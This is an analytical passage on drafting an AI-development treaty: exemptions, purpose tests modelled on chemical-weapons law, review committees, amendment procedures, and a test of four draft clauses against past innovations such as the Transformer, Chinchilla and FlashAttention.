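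The safest treaty exemption would list activities that don't change a model's abilities, such as testing finished models, studying their internal workings and trying to break their safeguards. New training methods would count as controlled research even when their purpose is safety. Researchers could then continue working on them under monitoring, and reviewers could decide separately whether to allow publication of a method that also made models more capable. The induction-heads case shows that the listed activities carry some risk too, but the finding improved small models modestly, and restricting all such research would make the halt harder to end.

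### Mathematics and general algorithms

The Fourier transform breaks a signal into its frequencies, and programs use it for tasks such as medical scans and music. For 60 years the standard method has needed about n log n operations for n data points. In October 2026 OpenAI published algorithms, found by AI, that need very slightly fewer operations for both the Fourier transform and the multiplication of large whole numbers. Scott Aaronson discussed them that month in *The Mathocalypse*. On 24 November OpenAI proved that about n√(log n) operations are enough for the Fourier transform, and that no method of the standard linear kind can do better. Andreas Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (2026) notes that a computer has checked the proof.

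For a million data points, the formulas differ by a factor of about 4.5. The formulas leave out fixed overhead, which could eliminate the saving in practice. Even a large practical saving would do little for today's language models, because their training is mostly matrix multiplication. If a developer used 5% of its training compute on Fourier transforms and they no longer needed any compute, the compute-equivalent gain would be only 1.05. But some alternatives to attention rely on Fourier transforms, and a faster transform would make those designs more attractive.

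The November draft almost certainly does not cover this work, because the work is not research on training methods and the saving is far from dramatic. The book version sets no minimum gain, so a mathematician working on Fourier transforms could reasonably ask whether it applies.

A more efficient way to multiply matrices would be a much harder case. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system had found a better way to divide up a matrix multiplication used in Gemini. That operation became 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. An algorithm that halved the computation needed for all large matrix multiplications would nearly halve the computation needed for training, and its inventor might never have thought about AI.

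An exemption for mathematics would work best if it covered general results but not their use in AI. Exempting all of mathematics would let a researcher present a new optimiser as a theorem about finding the lowest point of a surface, while restricting every algorithm that might save computation would put much of computer science under the treaty. With the narrower exemption, anyone could prove and publish theorems about multiplication or the Fourier transform, but adapting them to train neural networks would count as AI research. Someone could still run the adapted versions on an undeclared cluster, and the parties may have to accept that, since a ban on better multiplication would have very little support.

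### Judging a researcher's purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, deals with the same overlap between dangerous and ordinary work. Chlorine, for example, was a weapon in the First World War and also purifies drinking water. The convention therefore treats all toxic chemicals and their ingredients as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical attack. Lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion. It does not depend on a list, so it also covers newly invented poisons.

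An exemption based on purpose would be weak if governments had to take people's word for what a chemical is for, so the Chemical Weapons Convention also requires the types and quantities to be consistent with the permitted use. A few grams of nerve agent are enough to test a gas mask, so a stock of several tonnes would not qualify. A country may hold no more than one tonne of the most dangerous listed chemicals in total, and a laboratory may make less than 100 grams of them a year for medical or other research without declaring it.

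Part of this carries over to AI. The type would be the data, model and tests a team uses, and the quantity would be the compute. If a team says its new optimiser is for speech recognition on phones, inspectors would expect small models and recordings of speech. If they find a 9-billion-parameter model trained on web pages, they could reject that explanation without having to prove what the team intended.

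Benson-Tilsen points out that courts already judge states of mind. Murder depends on what the killer intended, and insider trading may be even harder to judge. A company set up to build a nuclear bomb would not be safe from prosecution just because its staff had so far only done calculations on a whiteboard. He says he knows almost nothing about policy, but the legal point is sound. He also suggests banning jobs whose descriptions mention building AGI. Employers could evade the ban by rewording their advertisements, but he expects it to slow the work anyway, because researchers like to publish and want society to approve of what they do.

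However, the criterion works less well for research results than for chemicals, for two reasons. A few dozen lines of code contain an entire training method, so no quantity of it is small enough to be harmless. And the owner's purpose no longer matters once others have a copy. A factory can lock up the chlorine it holds to treat water, but a biologist who publishes a more efficient optimiser for protein models also gives it to every chatbot developer. The purpose test is therefore more useful for deciding who may run an experiment than what they may publish.

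A broad criterion can also cover cases that nobody had in mind. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), prosecutors used the US law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention against a woman who had spread irritant chemicals on a rival's car, mailbox and doorknob, causing a minor burn. The law's wording seemed to cover her conduct, but the Supreme Court threw out the conviction, holding that Congress had not clearly meant the law to reach such a local crime.

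### Who rules on a project

Both MIRI versions give these decisions to a Research Controls division, to which every party sends a representative. The division classifies restricted research as controlled or banned, answers questions from researchers, and can change both the definition of restricted research and the boundary between the two classes. Neither version sets criteria for the division's decisions, a deadline for its answers, or a process for researchers to appeal.

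A drafter could settle the first point by tying the two classes to the exemptions. Research would be controlled if it used a restricted method for an exempt purpose, such as a medical model or a safety experiment, and the team agreed to monitoring. Research would be banned if its main result would be cheaper or more capable general-purpose models. This would provide a criterion for classifying research, though some cases would still be difficult.

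Researchers also need to know whether a project is allowed before they start it. American export rules let a company ask the Commerce Department to classify a product, and set a 14-day deadline for the answer. A similar service for AI would need 35 reviewers if one in ten of the roughly 70,000 people at the top AI conferences asked for a ruling each year and each reviewer handled 200 cases. Publishing the rulings would help others with similar projects, but it would also draw attention to any promising method that a ruling bans. The American tax authority publishes its private rulings with identifying details removed. The division would have to remove the key technical details instead, which might leave little for other researchers to learn from.

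Registering a project in advance would make relabelling harder. The team would file a page stating the task, the data, the method and the expected compute. If a registered speech project later produced a better chatbot, the team could not claim that it had been an exempt safety project. A team that wanted to keep its idea secret could file only a digital fingerprint of the page, as annawang suggests for models, and reveal the page if inspectors asked. But a dishonest team could file fingerprints of ten plans and reveal whichever one suited it, so the registry would have to allow only one fingerprint per project.

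A panel of people who did not make the original decision should hear any appeal. Research cannot be undone if the appeal fails, so the project should stop until the panel rules. The panel must have a deadline, because a doctoral student who waits a year for a decision has lost the project even if the panel allows it.

Under the November draft, the United States and China can each veto decisions of the technical body, which includes the division. An American or Chinese company that lost its case could ask its government to have the ruling overturned, which would be quicker than any appeal. A university in Kenya or Brazil would not have that option.

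### Pressure on the committee

Benson-Tilsen summarised this part of MIRI's plan as a committee that decides what counts as AGI research and then bans it. He worries that the committee would face constant pressure to restrict less, and that a committee can easily pretend to have drawn a good boundary when it has not. Once the committee has allowed a general method in drug discovery, a materials laboratory can ask for the same treatment. Each concession would look small, but after several years the exemptions may cover most of the research the ban was meant to stop.

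He also asked for examples of bodies that had handled unclear policy well under strong pressure. The parties to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, are one example. Developed countries agreed to stop using methyl bromide, a gas that kills pests in soil, by 2005, except where growers had no workable alternative. Strawberry and tomato growers in the United States pressed hard for exemptions. A technical committee reviewed the requests, and the parties decided on them at annual meetings. The US exemption fell from about 9,500 tonnes for 2005 to about 235 tonnes for 2016.

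Two features of that system would suit AI research. Exemptions expired, so growers had to prove their case again, and the parties measured exemptions in tonnes, so everyone could see whether the total was rising. An AI committee could make its exemptions last a year and publish how many it had granted. It could also apply the copying test to a random sample of exempt projects and report how many of their methods improved language models. The comparison is optimistic, though, because substitutes for methyl bromide kept getting better, which weakened the growers' case. An exemption for AI research becomes more valuable the longer everyone else is banned from doing it.

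### Fair notice and later changes

People who risk prison need to know what the law forbids. American courts strike down criminal laws that are too vague for an ordinary person to understand or that invite arbitrary enforcement. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another", after judges had disagreed for years about how to apply it. "Materially advance toward ASI" is at least as vague. A charge would be more likely to survive a vagueness challenge if the crime were ignoring a ruling addressed to the researcher or starting a project without registering it.

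Sudden changes to the definition raise the same problem. The November draft gives the Director-General a 30-day emergency power to change the boundaries of restricted research as well as the compute thresholds, so a lawful experiment could become illegal overnight. The treaty could require researchers to stop and report as soon as they learn of an emergency change, and punish only those who continue.

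The route for ordinary changes is unclear. Article VIII allows the technical body to change the definitions through the process in Article III. But Article III's list of articles for which the body may propose changes omits Article VIII, which appears only in the emergency provision. This looks like an oversight, and adding one word to the list would fix it.

Older treaties show how long such changes take when states keep more control. After the nerve-agent attack in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention added the Novichok family of agents to its schedules, the lists of chemicals subject to declaration and inspection. It was the first time they had changed the schedules. The Montreal Protocol has a faster procedure, called adjustment, for tightening limits on substances it already controls, but adding a new group of substances takes a full amendment.

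| Change | Proposed | Adopted | In force | Who is bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novichok agents added to the chemical schedules | October 2018 | November 2019 | June 2020 | All members |
| Faster phase-out of HCFC gases under the Montreal Protocol (adjustment) | March 2007 | September 2007 | May 2008 | All members |
| HFC gases added to the Montreal Protocol (Kigali Amendment) | 2009 | October 2016 | January 2019 | Only countries that ratify |

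The Novichok change took 20 months from proposal to effect, and the adjustment took 14. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, it falls by a factor of about six in 20 months and 3.6 in 14. Neither procedure could keep up with a sudden discovery. The delay did less harm in the chemical case because the general-purpose criterion already made the Salisbury attack illegal. The schedules only determine which chemicals countries must declare and inspectors must check. An AI treaty could copy this with a general rule that covers new methods immediately and a list for inspections that is updated more slowly. The general rule would need to be clear enough for a criminal court.

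Governments accept adjustments to the Montreal Protocol partly because an adjustment can only change the production limits for gases the treaty already covers. Adding a new gas requires ratification. The parties try to agree on adjustments by consensus, and if they fail, they need a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. MIRI's draft would let its technical body change the definition of restricted research itself, and only the United States and China could veto the change. Any other country that joined would be agreeing to imprison its scientists under future definitions it could not veto.

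An American veto over changes to the definition would not settle whether US courts could enforce the changes that passed. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), an environmental group argued that decisions by the Montreal Protocol's parties limited how much methyl bromide the government could allow. A federal appeals court held that decisions taken after ratification were political commitments, not law that it could enforce. It said that treating them as law would raise serious constitutional questions about giving legislative power to an international body. If Congress made banned research a crime, defendants would raise the same objection to every later change in the definition. Congress could avoid the objection by voting on each change, which would add delay, or by letting an American agency adopt the changes within limits set by statute.

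A division of powers like the Montreal Protocol's would suit both problems. The technical body could adjust numbers within categories the treaty already names, such as the compute-equivalent gain at which research on optimisers becomes restricted. These changes would bind all parties after a few months' notice. Adding a new category, such as research on brain-inspired AI, would require ratification. The Kigali Amendment took more than two years to come into force after adoption, so the parties would need the emergency power while ratification was pending, and for longer than 30 days.

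## Testing a draft clause on past discoveries

A drafter can compare these definitions by checking which would have covered discoveries that later mattered. The test below applies four clauses to ten past innovations, using only what people knew before each one appeared. It also applies them to a weather model and a medical-imaging network, which a treaty should not restrict. The test is this reference's own exercise, not a published result, and several of its verdicts are debatable.

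### The innovations

- Mixture-of-experts layers divide part of a network into many small networks, called experts, and send each word to only a few of them. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, made the idea work at large scale in January 2017.
- The Transformer uses attention to process all the words of a text at once, where recurrent networks read them in order. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, presented it in June 2017 as a translation model.
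- AdamW changes how the popular optimiser Adam applies weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights slightly at each step. It comes from Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*.
- ZeRO (October 2019) divides the data that training must keep in memory among the chips, so that each chip no longer stores a full copy.
- RMSNorm is a simpler way to keep the numbers inside a network within a stable range. It comes from Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*.
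- Chinchilla scaling is the recipe of about 20 tokens per parameter, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022).
- FlashAttention (May 2022) calculates attention in small blocks that fit in a chip's fastest memory, which gives the same answer sooner.
- DiLoCo (November 2023) lets poorly connected clusters train one model together while exchanging about 500 times less data.
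- DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) learned to reason through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check.
- AlphaEvolve (May 2025) is the AI system whose faster matrix multiplication cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

The two projects that should stay legal are GraphCast (December 2022), Google DeepMind's ten-day weather forecaster, and U-Net (May 2015), a network from the University of Freiburg that outlines cells in microscope images.

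The exercise treats all ten innovations as research the treaty should cover. This is a strict standard, since a drafter might be willing to permit research that yields a gain as small as AlphaEvolve's 1%.

### The four clauses

1. The list clause bans new versions of any method that leading AI models were using a year before the innovation appeared. Each entry describes a calculation, so code that gives the same outputs as a known method counts as known.
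2. The outcome clause bans research that a reviewer could expect in advance to halve the compute needed to train general-purpose AI, or to make large training runs practical outside monitored facilities. It exempts work on a single application.
3. The compute clause bans any project whose experiments use more than 10²² FLOP in total, or more than 16 H100-equivalents (15,840 trillion operations per second).
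4. The combined clause allows all research, but nobody may use a new general training method in a monitored run without approval. A method is new if its outputs differ from those of every approved method, and general if it also helps to train a language model.

A method caught by the combined clause is less restricted, because researchers can still invent and publish it. The outcome threshold is a halving because Gundlach and colleagues found that most single changes save less than that, and a tenfold threshold would miss nearly all of them.

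### The verdicts

Barnett supplies the compute figures for the Transformer, AdamW, ZeRO, RMSNorm, Chinchilla and FlashAttention. The other figures are estimates, explained below. "Close" marks a verdict that could easily have been the opposite.

| Innovation | FLOP | Trillion FLOP per second | List | Outcome | Compute | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts | Probably under 10²² | Up to 549 | Missed (close) | Caught (close) | Missed | Caught |
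| Transformer | 4.00 × 10¹⁹ | 85 | Caught (close) | Missed (close) | Missed | Caught |
| AdamW | 1.76 × 10¹⁹ | 329 | Caught | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| ZeRO | Negligible | 50,000 | Missed | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| RMSNorm | 1.37 × 10²⁰ | 149 | Caught | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Chinchilla scaling | 1.05 × 10²³ | Unknown | Caught | Missed (close) | Caught | Missed (close) |
| FlashAttention | 6.22 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
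| DiLoCo | Unknown | Unknown | Missed (close) | Caught | Missed (close) | Missed (close) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Up to 3.6 × 10²³ | 506,000 | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| AlphaEvolve | Unknown | Unknown | Missed | Missed | Unknown | Missed |
| GraphCast | Up to 8.5 × 10²² | 8,800 | Legal | Legal | False alarm (close) | Legal (close) |
| U-Net | Up to 2 × 10¹⁷ | About 5 | False alarm | Legal | Legal | Legal |

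The last row of the next table shows how many innovations each clause catches if none of the close and unknown cases count as caught, and how many if all of them do.

| | List | Outcome | Compute | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caught, of ten | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Missed | 5 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Unknown | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| False alarms, of two | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Possible range caught | 4 to 7 | 2 to 5 | 3 to 5 | 5 to 7 |

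The list, outcome and compute clauses mostly cover different research. A treaty that banned anything covered by at least one of them would have included eight of the ten innovations, missing only FlashAttention and perhaps AlphaEvolve. It would also have banned GraphCast and U-Net.

### Where the list and the outcome clause disagree

A list would easily cover AdamW and RMSNorm because each modifies a method already in wide use. Loshchilov and Hutter altered Adam to make AdamW, and Zhang and Sennrich made RMSNorm by removing one step from layer normalisation, which was part of the original Transformer. The outcome clause misses both, since nobody had reason to expect that either would halve training compute. Loshchilov and Hutter reported their results on small image-classification datasets, where AdamW lowered the error rate by 15%. A reviewer would have seen little connection to language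 models, yet both Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 use AdamW.

RMSNorm would be harder to judge after the fact because its effect on speed depends on the model and the software. Zhang and Sennrich measured running times 7% to 64% lower than with layer normalisation. An inspector who tested only the 64% case would have reported that RMSNorm more than halved the running time.

Mixture-of-experts gets the opposite verdicts from AdamW. The idea dates from 1991, but according to Shazeer and colleagues nobody had yet shown massive improvements from running only part of a network for each input, so a list of methods in use in January 2016 would probably have left it out. A list of every published idea would have included it, along with thousands that led to nothing. The outcome clause covers it because researchers had already proposed it as a way to make models much larger without a matching rise in computation.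 But a sceptical reviewer could have cited the earlier disappointing results and allowed the research.

Even measuring the saving in computation would have left its size open to dispute. The least computationally demanding of Shazeer's large models beat the best published result with 6% of the operations per word, a 17-fold saving. The chip-hours and speeds in the same paper imply a saving of about 12-fold over all of training. Gundlach and colleagues, comparing against modern models, use a 2-fold saving.

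For Chinchilla, a list from March 2021 would have included the 2020 scaling recipe and so covered any replacement for it. A reviewer would probably have expected the project to confirm the old recipe. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the result surprising and attributes the earlier error to extrapolating from the first part of training. Gundlach and colleagues cite work that attributes it to other causes, including small models and a failure to count some of the parameters. Experts still give different explanations, so a reviewer in 2021 could hardly have predicted the correction. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models to find it. They then used the compute budget of the 280-billion-parameter Gopher to train Chinchilla, a better model with 70 billion parameters.

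The outcome clause covers DiLoCo because its stated purpose was training across poorly connected sites, but the list does not, because the leading models of November 2022 were trained in one place. Drafters worried about hidden clusters might have covered DiLoCo by adding federated averaging, a related method from 2016, to the list.

Both clauses cover DeepSeek-R1, but the important discovery came before it. Developers were already using reinforcement learning on language models, and OpenAI's o1-preview had shown four months earlier how much the technique could improve reasoning.

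The list produces a false alarm on U-Net because the leading AI models of May 2014 were convolutional networks, and U-Net is a new version of one. U-Net is less harmless than it first appears, though, since developers later built image generators such as Stable Diffusion around the same design. GraphCast falls outside the list because it is a graph network, a type that leading general-purpose models did not use.

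### Estimating the missing compute figures

Shazeer and colleagues used at most 128 Nvidia K40 chips, which together had about half the peak speed of one H100. At full speed, the chips would have needed seven months to reach 10²² FLOP. The compute clause would have covered DeepSeekMoE, a refinement that Barnett puts at 1.19 × 10²³ FLOP, but that work came seven years after the original.

Barnett's compute figure for Chinchilla appears too low. By the standard formula, training the 70-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens took 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, more than five times Barnett's total for the whole paper. He may have counted only the smaller experiments, but the draft clause gives the same result with either figure.

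DeepSeek later reported that the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, the first version of R1, took 512 H800 chips about 198 hours. At peak speed, the chips would have performed 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP in that time, and even at 3% of peak they would have passed 10²² FLOP. Scher and colleagues give a much larger figure for R1, about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is similar to the compute for its base model.

DiLoCo's largest model had 400 million parameters. A single run of that size would need more than 4 trillion tokens to reach 10²² FLOP, so the project crosses the limit only if many experiments together used that much compute. Too little is known about AlphaEvolve's compute even to guess whether it crosses the limit. Testing short pieces of code takes few operations, but Google may have run the Gemini models that wrote the code on a very large cluster.

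GraphCast trained for about four weeks on 32 of Google's TPU v4 chips, which would be 2.1 × 10²² FLOP at the chips' peak speed. The team trained four versions with different amounts of weather data. If each took equally long, the whole project would have exceeded the limit unless the chips ran below 12% of their peak speed. If the clause applied to each run separately, GraphCast would probably be legal. U-Net trained for ten hours on one graphics card, which is far below the limit.

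### What the combined clause lets through

The combined clause covers AdamW and RMSNorm without affecting people who work on small models, because both methods would have needed approval only for use above 10²² FLOP. GraphCast might need monitoring because of its size, but the clause requires no approval for its graph network because it would not help a language model. GraphCast is still a close case, since somebody would have to judge whether the method would help.

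The draft clause misses Chinchilla because a scaling recipe appears in a training run only as ordinary settings, such as model size and number of training tokens. It would catch Chinchilla only if the approved list also set a permitted range for tokens per parameter. GPT-3 used about 1.7 tokens per parameter, so a narrow range around that figure would have excluded Chinchilla's 20. But some other large models of the time used far more tokens per parameter, and a range wide enough to include them would also have permitted Chinchilla.

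DiLoCo is technically a new general method, so using it in a monitored run would need approval. But a monitored data centre has little use for it because its connections are fast, and a group with several hidden sites would not apply for approval. DiLoCo therefore counts as a miss. Adding narrow ranges for settings and a separate ban on research into low-communication training would raise the clause's score from five to seven, but the ban would also bring back the problem of the hospitals that train a shared tumour detector.

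### The Transformer

The Transformer is the discovery that treaty drafters would most want to cover, and whether a clause covers it depends heavily on small choices of wording. A list written in June 2016 would have included attention, which translation systems already used with recurrent networks. "Attention Is All You Need" used a new version of attention, with an added scaling factor and eight attention calculations run in parallel, so a clause based on that list would cover the paper.

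"Attention Is All You Need" mainly proposed removing the recurrent network, and nothing on the draft clause's list prohibits removing a component. A team trying to comply could have used a published form of attention. When Vaswani and colleagues reduced the eight parallel attention calculations to one, the translation score fell from 25.8 to 24.9, which was still a strong result. That test kept the new scaling factor, so a version that fully complied with the clause might have scored lower.

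The outcome clause misses the Transformer because a reviewer would have seen a translation project. "Attention Is All You Need" covers only one other task, analysing English grammar, and doesn't mention plans for images, audio and video until its conclusion. A reviewer who looked beyond the application might still have restricted the project, because faster training was one of the team's stated aims.

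The published results would not have settled how large the gain was, because it depended on the comparison. On English to German, the smaller Transformer scored 27.3 after 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP of training. The best earlier single model scored 26.03 with six times as much compute, and the best earlier combination of several models scored 26.36 with 23 times as much. A rule banning tenfold gains in training efficiency would allow the Transformer on the first comparison and ban it on the second. On English to French, the same small model scored below every earlier system whose training compute the paper lists.

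The compute clause would not have covered the original Transformer research, because the published experiments used 1/250 of the compute limit. The combined clause would have applied much later, when developers began training Transformers above 10²² FLOP. GPT-3, at about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, appeared in 2020. The approval body would then have had three years of evidence, including GPT-2, and could have made a far better decision than any reviewer in 2017. But by then AI laboratories around the world also knew how to build a Transformer, and a refusal would have bound only those who used monitored chips.

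### FlashAttention

None of the four clauses covers FlashAttention. Chips often spend more time moving numbers in and out of memory than doing arithmetic. FlashAttention avoids storing the full table of comparisons between words and recalculates some values when it needs them again. It performs slightly more operations but finishes sooner. The FlashAttention paper reported training GPT-2 up to three times as fast as a common implementation, and BERT 15% faster than a well-tuned one.

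The list and the combined clause do not cover FlashAttention because its outputs match those of ordinary attention, which makes it a known method. The outcome clause does not cover it because it does not reduce the number of operations. ZeRO and AlphaEvolve's faster code are exempt from these clauses for the same reasons, but ZeRO broke the hardware limit by using the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

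These misses do less damage than you might expect from their number. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP allows the same amount of calculation however quickly the chips do it. The hardware limit does become weaker, but Scher and colleagues assume that chips run at half their peak speed, so perfect software could at most double the output of 16 H100s and cut the time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP from two years to one. Lowering the limit to eight H100s, which they mention as a possible revision, would cancel that gain.

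Besides speeding up training, FlashAttention provided one new ability. It made training on much longer documents practical because its memory use grows in proportion to the text's length, while ordinary attention's grows with the square of the length.

A drafter could extend the combined clause to any code that produces the same outputs faster. Reviewers would then have to approve routine updates to the software that every laboratory uses, and a lower hardware limit already closes most of the gap that the extension would address.

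### Limits of the test

Hindsight affects the choice of cases and probably some of the verdicts. All ten innovations are famous because they worked, and a reviewer in 2026 can easily assume that a list from 2016 would have included attention. Ten hand-picked cases also cannot give a reliable success rate.

Two controls are even weaker evidence about false alarms. Zhang and Sennrich's review of earlier work is more informative. It describes eight other ways to normalise a network, and only layer normalisation became standard in large language models. A list entry broad enough to cover normalisation would have caught RMSNorm, but it would also have restricted research on many methods like the other seven.

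The test also covers only published work, so it leaves out secret methods and most failed experiments. These failures matter more for some verdicts than for others. The Transformer's inventors would have needed 250 times their published compute to reach 10²² FLOP. FlashAttention's inventors would have needed only 16 times theirs, and a long series of failed attempts might have used that much.

Researchers would also have behaved differently under a treaty. ZeRO's inventors could have stayed below the hardware limit by using only a few chips to show that it saves memory. Others would have turned to ideas that need little compute to test, which a compute clause is least likely to catch. Some would have obeyed the law and left the field, and the table does not count the discoveries their departure would have prevented.

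Catching one paper also does not prevent the discovery. In 2017, at least three other designs, the Extended Neural GPU, ByteNet and ConvS2S, were also meant to reduce the step-by-step calculation that made recurrent networks slow. All three used convolution, and ByteNet and ConvS2S were competing with the Transformer on translation. If a regulator had stopped Vaswani's team, one of the other teams might have tried attention next.
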